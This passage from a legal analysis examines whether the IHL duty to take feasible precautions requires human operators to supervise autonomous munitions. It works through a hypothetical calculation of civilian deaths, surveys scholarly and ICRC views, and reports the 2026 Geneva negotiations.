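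The army must also have reason to expect that the alternative will cause less harm to civilians, and human involvement does not guarantee this. Schmitt and Thurnher pointed out that an autonomous weapon might carry better sensors than the available crewed systems, or make better decisions than a person in a dangerous or fast-changing environment. The clause could then require the army to choose the autonomous weapon over the human-controlled one, because human control matters under the clause only as a way of reducing harm to civilians.

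This objection is much stronger against replacing an autonomous weapon than against supervising one. An operator who flies a drone by remote control makes mistakes that the software would have avoided. An operator who can only stop an autonomous munition's strikes cannot add mistaken ones, so the number of mistaken strikes should stay the same or fall. Supervision could still do harm indirectly. Engineers might accept a less careful target profile because they are counting on the operator, or carriers that the operator wrongly spares might go on to shell a town.

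The condition concerning loss of military advantage is the hardest to apply. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that the attacker must choose the least harmful means "without sacrificing military advantage", which suggests that any real loss of effectiveness excuses the attacker from this duty. But they also treated feasibility as a matter of reasonableness, and accepted that an attacker must run a greater risk to spare civilians if a reasonable attacker in the same position would. The second view fits the accepted definition of "feasible" better, because the humanitarian considerations in that definition would never change the result if every loss of military advantage were decisive.

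### A hypothetical calculation

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose munitions over the road will make ten engagements, meaning that their software will select a vehicle and prepare to strike it ten times. In 4% of engagements the vehicle is civilian, and each strike on a civilian vehicle kills three people. Without supervision, the expected number of civilian deaths is 10 × 0.04 × 3 = 1.2. The other 9.6 engagements, on average, hit troop carriers.

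Now the army adds an operator. The link works 80% of the time, and when it does, the operator notices and stops 60% of the mistaken strikes. The operator therefore prevents 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of them, and the other 52% go ahead. Expected deaths fall to 1.2 × 0.52, or about 0.62. The operator also wrongly stops 5% of valid strikes while the link is up, which loses 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the valid targets.

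The army could also program the munition to hold its fire whenever the link is down. A mistaken strike then happens only if the link is working and the operator misses the mistake, which is true of 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the original mistakes. Expected deaths fall to about 0.38. But the munition now fails to strike 24% of the valid targets it finds, because the link is down for 20% of them and the operator wrongly spares another 4%.

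If jamming or distance cuts the link to 10%, the operator prevents only 6% of the mistaken strikes, and expected deaths are about 1.13. Holding fire would bring that number close to zero, but only because the munition would hardly ever attack.

| Hypothetical arrangement | Expected civilian deaths | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 1.20 | 0% |
| Link works 80% of the time, strikes continue without it | 0.62 | 4% |
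| Link works 80% of the time, weapon holds fire without it | 0.38 | 24% |
| Link works 10% of the time, strikes continue without it | 1.13 | 0.5% |
| Link works 10% of the time, weapon holds fire without it | 0.05 | 90.5% |

The example assumes that operators catch 60% of mistakes, but real operators may catch far more or far fewer. It also assumes that the link fails at random. A real link might fail mostly near the town, where buildings block the signal and civilian traffic is heaviest, and supervision would then save fewer lives than the table shows. On the other hand, the calculation treats every carrier that the munition passes up as lost for good. If the link comes back after two minutes and the carriers are still on the road, holding fire delays the attack only briefly.

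The calculation also assumes that the launch was lawful. The ICRC might call it indiscriminate, because a commander who knows the 4% figure can arguably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Other lawyers may tolerate more error, since IHL sets no maximum failure rate, as Bruun and colleagues note. Even so, participants in the Stockholm workshop thought that a user should know the risk of misidentification and how and when they can interact with the weapon. A commander who has never asked about either has no basis for saying that supervision would not have helped.

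### Which choices the law compels

The law most plausibly requires an operator when the alternative is no supervision and the army has the 80% link and a free crew. The operator roughly halves the expected deaths, saving 0.58 lives but destroying 0.38 fewer troop carriers, or about two carriers for every three lives saved. On the strictest reading of Schmitt and Thurnher's test, losing 4% of the valid targets might excuse the army from using the operator. But the probability of success is not the same as the number of carriers destroyed. If the attack is meant to halt an enemy column, and destroying seven carriers is enough, the operator's occasional wrong decision barely changes the probability of success. The army would do better to argue that the crew had more important work, or that the radio signal would have given away the launch site.

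With the 10% link, the operator saves about 0.07 lives. The reduction in carriers destroyed is proportionally smaller too, so the ratio between the two is unchanged, but the army still has to provide a whole crew and keep transmitting for the whole flight. A reasonable commander could decide that the crew would protect more civilians elsewhere, and the clause probably does not require such supervision. The duty of choice still requires the planners to consider using another munition in the store if it has a better link, or attacking tomorrow, when the jamming has stopped, if the carriers will still be on the road.

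They also have to consider precautions other than supervision. Suppose that confining the search to a stretch of road with little civilian traffic cut the rate of mistakes from 4% to 1%. Expected deaths without supervision would fall to 0.3, and the operator with the 80% link would save 0.14 lives instead of 0.58. Article 57 requires *all* feasible precautions, so the army could not treat the smaller search area as a complete substitute for the operator, but it would need a weaker military reason to do without one.

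It is much harder to say whether the munition must also hold fire when the 80% link is down. Holding fire would save another 0.24 lives and give up another 1.92 carriers, or eight carriers for each life. The ratio is the same for the unsupervised attack as a whole, 9.6 carriers for 1.2 deaths, because holding fire removes only the fifth of the attack that nobody can watch. The duty to minimise harm applies even when the harm would not be excessive, so a commander who has judged that the unsupervised attack would not cause excessive harm cannot settle the question by applying the same judgement to that fifth. But the commander cannot tell from the word "feasible" whether eight carriers are too many to give up for one life.

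The rest of the article gives no rate of exchange between military value and civilian lives either. Schmitt and Thurnher came close to suggesting one when they discussed how to program a limit on civilian harm into an autonomous weapon. They thought "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian" would generally be reasonable in an intense war, though they called the choice of a threshold very subjective. They were writing about proportionality, where such a figure is an upper limit on harm, and about tanks rather than troop carriers. If a commander nevertheless used the figure to decide on precautions, and valued a carrier the same as a tank, the army would have to provide the operator but would not have to hold fire. If a carrier were worth only a tenth of a civilian life, the army would have to do both.

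## Scholarship and advocacy: how this differs from requiring human judgment in every attack

Under the supervision claim, a commander might be allowed to launch a munition with nobody watching it if jamming has nearly cut the link, provided the attack complies with the other rules. Many campaigners think this concedes too much. In their view, IHL requires human judgment in every attack, so an army that cannot supply it must not use the weapon. The two positions base the duty on different legal grounds, and a lawyer who rejects one may still accept the other. They are easy to confuse because both can lead to a person sitting at a screen.

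### Four differences between the claims

| | Supervision claim | Human-judgment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | The duty to take feasible precautions | All the rules on targeting, read as rules that only people can apply |
| Conditions | Supervision must be practicable and reduce civilian harm | None |
| When a person must act | While the weapon operates | Before launch or at each strike (supporters disagree) |
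| If human involvement is impracticable | The attack may go ahead if it complies with the other rules | The attack is unlawful |

If the judgment may come before launch, the human-judgment claim can require less than the supervision claim. Suppose a commander carefully studies the road, the traffic and the target profile, then launches the munition without an operator, although a trained crew and a good link are available. The commander's judgment satisfies the human-judgment claim, but the army has not taken a feasible precaution that the supervision claim requires.

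If the human-judgment claim means that someone must judge each strike as it happens, it requires much more than the supervision claim. It would make it unlawful to use a ship's gun that shoots down a missile within seconds of detecting it, even with no civilians for miles around. The supervision claim would not prohibit using the gun, because nobody could practicably intervene and there is no civilian harm to reduce.

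### The case for human judgment

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), a working paper on the duty to verify targets, reports the ICRC's position that the targeting rules themselves presuppose human judgment about the particular context. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and in the ICRC's words such decisions "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Machines may perform some technical tasks but may not decide whether an object is a military objective.

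The ICRC's reason is that the status of a person or object depends on context and values, which a general target profile cannot capture. If the crew of a troop carrier ties a white sheet to the hatch and drives slowly towards enemy lines to surrender, the vehicle still matches the profile. A person would probably understand the sheet at once, but the weapon could respond to it only if a programmer had foreseen it.

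*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a related technical problem. The law's terms may be vague on purpose, to leave room for expert judgment and to let others challenge a commander's decision afterwards. But a system that learns which targets are lawful needs precise labels, and vague rules can hardly supply them.

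Supporters also rely on the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", because they take "those" to mean people. Sari reports that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 drew on this wording at a 2016 ICRC meeting. Moyes argued that a machine may not identify and attack a target unless someone applies legal judgment to "that specific military objective at that time". On this view, a commander's general approval of attacks on troop carriers would not be enough.

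Human Rights Watch made a broader case in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which prompted much of the legal debate. According to *Out of the Loop*, the organisation argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards and would also undermine "essential non-legal safeguards for civilians". It thought nobody could program a weapon to reproduce the psychological processes that proportionality requires. But the ban it proposed did not cover weapons that a person oversees, so it would apparently have allowed a munition with an attentive operator.

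Campaigners often express their demand as "meaningful human control". In a 2016 briefing paper that Jensen quotes, Heather Roff and Moyes derived it from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. The second premise applies equally to supervision, since an operator with a blurred picture and two seconds to react cannot meaningfully supervise an attack.

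The phrase is vague, however. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out that it could cover anything from the designer's choices to an operator's ability to step in during an attack. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Jensen cites, noted that nobody had settled whether it means control by the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders the attack, or the soldier who carries it out. A commander could not tell from the phrase alone whether to assign an operator to the munition.

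The claim that every attack requires human judgment also depends heavily on why machines should not be allowed to make these decisions. If the reason is that machines make them badly, the objection will weaken as software improves, and it is already weak for some targets. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts enemy radars, recognises a target by the same radar signal that puts it in the target category. If the reason is that the law reserves the decisions for people, however well a machine performs, supporters need a rule to that effect. The best candidate is the phrase "those who plan or decide", which identifies who must ensure that precautions are taken but does not clearly forbid them to use a machine for part of the work.

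### Critics who could accept supervision

Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and that a machine may one day perform it as well as a person or better. The parties to the CCW have never agreed that the law requires a person to take part in selecting targets, so in Jensen's view no such requirement exists. Jensen thinks lawyers should ask for the "best application possible" of the law instead of the "best application humanly possible".

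Jensen also uses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show how little the person who releases a weapon may judge for themselves. An F-16 pilot flies in bad weather to bomb a target that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. The pilot cannot see the target properly and does no legal analysis, relying instead on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. The example is a good argument against the view that legal judgment must take place in the cockpit. It gives less support to the use of an autonomous munition, because nobody has reviewed the particular truck that the munition will find, as the targeting cell did with the pilot's target.

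These arguments are compatible with the supervision claim, and parts of the article support it. Jensen writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence it receives from outside or develops internally. If the software cannot recognise mattresses on a roof as a sign of a fleeing family, the munition needs a way to receive that evidence from outside. Jensen would presumably accept a munition that recognised the family by itself. Jensen also acknowledges that some attacks, such as a missile launch, cannot be called back.

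The "best application possible" may support supervision more strongly than Jensen intended. If an operator and the software together make fewer mistakes than the software alone, the best possible application of the law includes the operator. Jensen relies on a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said that human control can be a useful means of implementing the law but should not be an end in itself. Under the supervision claim, human control is only a means, and the army can do without it when it would not help.

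*Out of the Loop* calls an outright ban on autonomous weapons "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Schmitt and Thurnher expected staffing, communications and speed to lead the United States to abandon its practice of keeping a person in the loop. By one estimate, operating a single Predator drone took at least 55 people. An enemy could jam the link to a remotely operated aircraft or attack it through its computers, and future battles might move too fast for operators to follow.

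These are serious arguments against requiring an operator everywhere, but they show only that supervision will sometimes be impracticable, which supporters of the conditional claim already accept. The staffing figure comes from a remotely piloted aircraft, and an operator who only has to stop mistaken strikes might watch several munitions at once. Since Schmitt and Thurnher accept a duty to use other feasible means of identification, they could accept an operator on the same terms, provided this did not deprive the attacker of a real military advantage.

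Thurnher's later chapter predicts systems that react "blindingly fast" and work reliably without supervision. If so, operators will have fewer mistakes to catch and less time to catch them, and the supervision claim will seldom require an operator. But this prediction concerns the facts to which the rule applies and does not change the rule. Even Thurnher's conclusion that many uses would be lawful allows that other attacks could be unlawful because they lack an operator.

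### Sparing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill

Shany and Shereshevsky call for almost the same arrangement as the one in the supervision claim, but for a reason unrelated to mistakes. They define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. They assume, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as a soldier, but they worry that it would use force to the full extent the law allows.

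IHL permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers but does not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. The shot would have been lawful, and an autonomous weapon with a good target profile would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky think human dignity depends on keeping such choices open, both for the person who may fire and for the person who may hope to be spared.

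The hypothetical calculation of civilian deaths on the road assumed that the operator wrongly stopped 5% of valid strikes while the link was up, and it counted these stops only as a military disadvantage. On Shany and Shereshevsky's view, some of these stops might be the best reason for having an operator. Article 57 does not support that view, because its precautions protect civilians, not the soldiers in the carriers.

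The two scholars acknowledge that their legal basis in IHL is weak. They find it hard to identify a rule that requires meaningful human control, and they assume that an army could respect the duty of precaution without it. They therefore consider the Martens clause, a treaty passage more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience" where specific rules are lacking. But they see a danger in basing duties on such general principles. If humanitarian lawyers can derive new restrictions from the principle of humanity, military lawyers may derive new permissions from military necessity, which could leave civilians worse off.

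Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It added that states should not develop or use such weapons unless they have established that their use is compatible with the right to life. But the committee did not answer these questions, and human rights law has hardly ever governed targeting decisions in battle. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not accept the argument.

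Shany and Shereshevsky's position differs most from the supervision claim when the weapon performs very well. If the software were so good that an operator could catch no further mistakes, Article 57 would give no reason to keep the operator. They would still want one, although they concede that a great reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection.

### Who verifies the target after launch

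Sari rejects the ICRC's view that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine, but reaches a conclusion very close to the supervision claim. Sari begins by dividing the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that this object is the one the weapon is about to hit.

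The need for confirmation follows from the words "the objectives to be attacked", which refer to particular people and objects. Even if rocket launchers are certain to be military objectives, the shape on the sensor may be a lorry. When a commander launches a munition to search for troop carriers, it has not yet found a vehicle to confirm. Sari concludes that the commander cannot finish verifying the target at launch and that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has identified a particular vehicle.

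This creates a difficulty for the ICRC, which holds that people must make the legal assessments and must do so before activating an autonomous weapon. If only people may verify a target, and they cannot finish before activation, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up the claim that people must always make the legal assessments.

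The ICRC's partial answer is that users should restrict the targets, the area and the duration until they can realistically assess every possible strike in advance. If a commander has checked that the only vehicles in a fenced depot are troop carriers, it hardly matters which one the munition strikes. A commander cannot do this on an open road, where unchecked vehicles can arrive at any time.

Sari argues that if people can feasibly carry out some or all of the verification, and can do so with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. Sari would let an army delegate all four tasks when human involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage would practically disappear. Even then, the weapon must be able to verify targets to the required standard, and the military benefit must outweigh the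 likely humanitarian harm.

The argument is particularly useful for trucks that the software mistakes for carriers, because it treats these errors under a duty that is clearly about mistaken identity. A family car next to a real carrier raises questions of proportionality, which Sari argues planners also cannot fully answer before the weapon has chosen its target. The army then has three options. It can send the sensor data to a person, which causes delay. It can let the software assess proportionality, although almost everyone agrees that current systems cannot do this adequately. Or it can program the munition to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its military value.

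A sceptic could question whether a planner's duties continue after launch. Sari relies partly on military manuals, such as the British one, which requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists as circumstances change. Those passages concern the period before someone fires, when a person can still act on new information. Extending them to a munition already in flight requires further argument, which is easier to make if the munition has a data link.

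### The ICRC's clarification of September 2026

The ICRC has also explained that its position does not require someone to control the weapon at every moment. At the GGE session that ended on 4 September 2026, its delegate agreed with several states, including France and Switzerland, that IHL does not always require people to control the weapon directly. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate said that people must instead control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC does not regard this as a new standard because, in its view, existing rules require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

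Direct control of the munition means that someone can steer it or stop it in flight. A commander can sometimes control its effects without that ability, for instance by sending it over uninhabited desert for ten minutes. The clarification therefore fits poorly with a literal reading of the ICRC's 2019 statement that weapons must remain under human supervision. It fits much better with the supervision claim, under which the need for an operator can vary with the place and length of the search.

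The delegate was less flexible about the control measures in the text that states were negotiating. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, although the details could vary. It pointed out that some of the measures require only that a user "can" do certain things, so the user must have the ability but need not always use it. A user can be able to intervene without supervising the weapon. If nobody is at the screen, a munition with a working stop command would still strike the trucks. On these measures, the ICRC asks for less than the supervision claim when a crew is available, and for more when the army has a good military reason to use a munition without such controls.

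The ICRC also still uses the campaigners' phrase. In the title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it warns states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The wording is compatible with control over effects, but a reader who has not followed the Geneva discussions could easily take it to mean a person controlling each strike.

### Why advocates still want a treaty

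Article 57 may already require supervision in some attacks. One reason to campaign for a treaty that says so is that a conditional duty is difficult to enforce. Whether supervision was feasible depends on the state of the link, jamming and the crew's other tasks, and the attacker usually controls the evidence about these. An inspector could check much more easily whether a type of munition has a stop command, and could do so before a war begins.

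The ICRC gives further reasons for new rules in an advocacy paper. It accepts that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons, but says that the existing law "does not provide all the answers". It argues that new rules would give developers clarity, spare them costly redesigns and promote common standards across countries. A treaty could also reach armies whose autonomous weapons can't be supervised, by requiring the necessary controls at the design stage.

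Advocates also want rules that could not be derived from the duty of precaution on any reading. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft elements of an agreement and said they captured much of the group's discussion. It presented the paper as a list of critical elements for a legally binding instrument. It wanted to keep what states had drafted and add a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people and a rule limiting the weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

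A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a utility truck becomes one only when soldiers use it. The ICRC's delegate explained in September that restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would lower the risk of striking something that had become a civilian object by the time of the attack. The restriction would protect families in utility trucks even when supervision was impossible, because no army could lawfully program an autonomous munition to target utility trucks. It would offer less protection to families whose vehicles the software mistakes for troop carriers, so an operator could still be useful.

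Shany and Shereshevsky prefer new rules for a different reason. They think soldiers are more likely to follow clear rules than duties lawyers derive from general principles. But they doubt that states will agree on such rules soon and warn that waiting is risky while the technology advances quickly, so they also look for support in existing law. The supervision claim is a similar argument for the interim, but it has a firmer basis because it relies on a specific duty that states have already accepted.

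The campaign's demands have become more specific. Thurnher described the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, as a coalition seeking a comprehensive ban before the weapons existed. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) was urging states to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. By its count, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to do so. The GGE's mandate was due to expire that year, and the coalition saw the CCW's review conference in November as a turning point. Campaigners had also had a chance to comment on the draft. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported on an online meeting in January at which the GGE's chair presented changes to observers, including civil society organisations.

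A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and armies might come to treat its minimum measures as all that the law requires. The ICRC insists that the measures are not optional, which addresses the danger that states will do less than the minimum but not that they will do no more. Article 57 would continue to apply alongside the treaty, so an army that had fitted its weapons with the stop command would still have to consider whether it could spare someone to use it.

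## Government statements: what states accepted and refused in Geneva

Only governments can make a reading of Article 57 authoritative, by agreeing on it or by treating it as law for long enough. They have discussed autonomous weapons in the GGE for about a decade. The most useful part of those discussions is about whether someone must still be able to stop a weapon after launch.

In 2019 the group adopted a report by consensus. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, the American delegate recalled that paragraph 23(f) of the report included the idea that IHL could make it necessary to intervene in a weapon's operation, to the extent feasible. If that account is right, states that joined the consensus cannot easily maintain that IHL has no bearing on intervention after launch. But the word "could" does not specify when an army must intervene, so a government might accept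 the paragraph and never assign an operator to a munition.

The transcripts of the 2026 meetings come from speech-recognition software and are not official records. The software transcribed LAWS, the usual abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, as "laws", "loss" and once "flows". The transcripts are therefore better evidence of a government's position than of its exact words.

### The draft of December 2025

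From 2024 to 2026 the GGE had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. It worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" leaves open whether a munition circling over a road needs an operator.

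Under a more specific clause, states should ensure that users can deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. An army could therefore choose just one of the two. A munition that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the clause without any radio link, but it would not protect families whose trucks turn onto the road after forty minutes. An army that chose user deactivation instead would still not be required to have anyone at the screen to send the command.

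Other clauses would have made supervision more effective where an army chose to provide it. They called for limiting the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, providing interfaces that people can understand, and reducing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. But like the deactivation clause, they set out only what states "should" do. The draft also began with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so it records what states were willing to keep discussing, not what they had accepted.

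### Control before launch or throughout the flight

By the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the chair had proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to apply "human" to both nouns, and Pakistan's delegate worried that the new order would suggest a machine could control itself. The United Kingdom preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the control an armed force needs.

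Israel also supported the change. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people might exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, "without implying continuous human supervision throughout all the stages of the operation".

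The chair's draft partly adopted that view. Under it, people would exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with IHL. A commander can determine this before launch, so the draft would seem to permit a munition that nobody can recall if the commander has studied the traffic on the road and concluded in good faith that civilians are unlikely to appear.

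Ireland proposed stricter wording. It accepted that the law does not demand constant direct control, but, as other delegates quoted it, it wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" and to do so "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore, thinking of air defence, called this impossible in practice, and Finland wanted to delete the reference to the whole operation. Israel had "serious concerns" about the proposal. It also objected to the chair's milder proviso, because in its view IHL does not require a human determination for each use. It suggested requiring only that the use comply with IHL, however the army achieved this.

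Norway gave the most developed legal answer. Its delegate said that a determination before activation may sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Norway therefore wanted the Irish wording to mention reassessment expressly. It denied that this would require constant direct control. Norway said that if the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon "at whatever time that judgment is required".

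Norway drew this inference from the duty of constant care, while the ICRC drew much the same one from the duty to cancel an attack. The duty to cancel depends on what "becomes apparent", so an army could argue that it had no duty because nobody was looking. Constant care weakens that argument, because a commander who must reassess the attack while the munition is over the road needs someone to look at the road.

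Another weakness of Norway's proposal is that, as its delegate read it out, the sentence saying people "must retain the capacity" to act on their judgments did not mention feasibility. If unexpected jamming cut an army's link to a weapon, the army would fail to meet this wording as soon as circumstances called for a new judgment, even if it had done everything practicable to keep the link working. The supervision claim does not require this much. In the transcript, Norway also asks for this capacity "through" the operation, where the Irish version had "throughout". This may be a software transcription error, since Norway went on to defend "throughout", but the two words could lead to different results for a munition that is out of contact for part of its flight.

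The United Kingdom also cited Article 57, but for a different purpose. Its delegate pointed out that the article requires judgments about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, and said that armed forces put those judgments into practice through measures of control. This emphasis fits the planning duties in paragraph 2(a), whereas Norway's fits the general duty in paragraph 1. The readings are compatible, since an army can have duties both before and after launch. The British delegate also warned against concentrating on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. That warning supports having other safeguards in addition to an operator, but gives little reason to do without one.

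### Care, capacity and real-time control

Pakistan identified the point on which the two camps differed. Its delegate noted that the United States had also suggested that people should give effect to their judgments, including through measures taken before use. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan objected that if this means only acting with care, a diligent commander has done enough "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

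Suppose the commander spends a day checking the road, chooses a quiet hour and sets a narrow target profile, then launches a munition without a link. The commander has been careful but has no capacity to stop the strike on the trucks. Article 57 does not clearly belong on either side of Pakistan's distinction. "Constant care" and "feasible precautions" describe conduct, but choosing a weapon that someone can stop is also conduct, and it gives an army that capacity. A commander who could have taken a munition with a link from the same store, without any military disadvantage, was arguably not careful enough.

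Sri Lanka took the most demanding position. It called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" that would let machines carry out attacks "without active real-time human supervision". Its delegate said that autonomous operation without continuous oversight undermines distinction and precaution when the battlefield is changing, and that timely deactivation requires real-time control. This resembles the strict form of the human-judgment claim. However, Sri Lanka also said it understood the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at compromise.

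Sri Lanka also feared that armies would cite the operational context to lower the level of control, and it wanted minimum requirements that no commander could waive. This concern applies directly to the claim that supervision is a feasible precaution, because a duty that depends on feasibility is hard to enforce. That is a good reason to want a firm rule in a treaty, but a weaker reason to read one into Article 57, which makes most of its precautions depend on what is feasible.

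Several states sought arrangements between constant supervision and no supervision. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the September draft had dropped. Norway explained that a weapon could carry out a certain number of engagements before someone had to authorise it again. If the munitions over the road needed new authorisation after every two strikes, an operator could look at the wreckage before they continued. This would be too late for the trucks already hit but might spare others in the line. Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit, though it also found the Irish proposal promising.

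### The American proposal

In response to the worry that a long time might pass between a human judgment and its effects, the United States delegate suggested adding an item to the list of measures that states might take. The item covered "measures to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" and measures to "monitor and intervene" in a weapon's operation "as necessary under these rules", meaning the IHL rules on attacks. The delegate presented it as building on paragraph 23(f) of the 2019 report.

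This proposal is the closest in the United Nations transcript to the supervision claim. It covers watching the weapon as well as stopping it, bases the need for these measures on existing law, and applies only where they are feasible. It also resembles the "everything feasible" standard of customary Rule 19. Because the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, its view of the general rules on attacks is particularly useful as evidence of customary law.

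The second half of the American wording matters more than the first for a munition that searches for a long time. The United States has suggested in the past that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and an "engagement" could likewise begin only when the munition selects a truck. An operator would then have a few seconds to cancel the engagement, but monitoring the weapon's operation can start at launch and continue for all forty minutes.

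The United States delegation regarded three measures as always necessary: using the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, assessing their anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians. In its view, feasibility affects how thoroughly an army carries out these measures, but not whether it must do so. It considered intervention and deactivation "at times not feasible", and therefore did not accept that every autonomous weapon needs a stop command. Its explanation implies, however, that intervention is feasible at other times.

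The United States wanted to replace the words "in a timely manner" in the text on deactivation, arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on the operation of weapons. It proposed feasible measures to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated", a test modelled on the mine rules in the amended Protocol II. This test would not help the families on the road, because it would give the army no reason to switch off the munition while troop carriers may yet arrive and it still serves its purpose. Any protection for the families would have to come from the separate item on intervention.

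In its offer, the United States did not accept human control as a legal standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the US delegation refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. US domestic policy, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the mission. The article gives the example of a defensive counter-drone system, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban setting. The same reasoning would also favour supervising a munition on a road near a town, although the counter-drone comparison comes from the article, not the directive, and the directive is policy rather than an interpretation of Article 57.

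A state can refuse a general standard of human control and still accept that its army may have to intervene in some attacks. Israel made a similar distinction when it described human judgment and control as possible means of complying with IHL and denied that they are a separate rule. Australia likewise called them a means to comply and not "a distinct legal obligation". Such means can still be compulsory in a particular attack if the army has no other feasible way to reduce the danger to civilians, but neither government drew that conclusion.

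The competing proposals would probably lead to different results if a commander launched a munition without a link over a road where the traffic was likely to change:

| Proposal | What people would have to do after activation | Munition without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft of 1 September | Nothing specific, if they have already determined that the use will comply with IHL | Acceptable if they could properly make that determination |
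| Israel | Nothing specific, if the use complies with IHL | Acceptable if the use complies |
| Ireland | Keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation | Not acceptable |
| Norway | Keep that capacity, including when changed circumstances require a new judgment | Not acceptable if the law requires a new judgment during the flight |
| Sri Lanka | Control the weapon in real time | Not acceptable |
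| United States | Take feasible measures to monitor and intervene, as IHL requires | Depends on whether a link counts as feasible |

The result under the American proposal depends on whether feasibility is judged from when planners choose the munition or only once it is in the air. Neither the proposal nor Article 57 settles this. If the item were read together with the duty to choose means of attack carefully, the earlier starting point would be the better reading.

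### What survived in the September report

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had changed the reference to applicable law to match the preamble of the CCW, as the United States had wanted. He had also removed a paragraph because states could not agree whether to use "shall" or a weaker verb. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. The chair moved the discussion of human control to an informal meeting that evening, so the public record of the formal session does not show which states conceded which words.

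The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on the text on Saturday. The dates probably differ because the chair proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets delegates keep working past a deadline as though it had not arrived.

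Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of the weapons, which covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, causing deaths, without an operator intervening. Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the description only a mixed success, because it leaves important questions unresolved.

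The word "capable" is important for supervision. Before the adoption, the chair said for the record that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected tests based on a system's designed purpose or primary function (United Nations transcript, 4 September). A munition with both a supervised and an unsupervised mode is therefore covered in either mode. Assigning an operator is a way to use such a weapon responsibly, but the weapon still counts as autonomous and the report's safeguards still apply.

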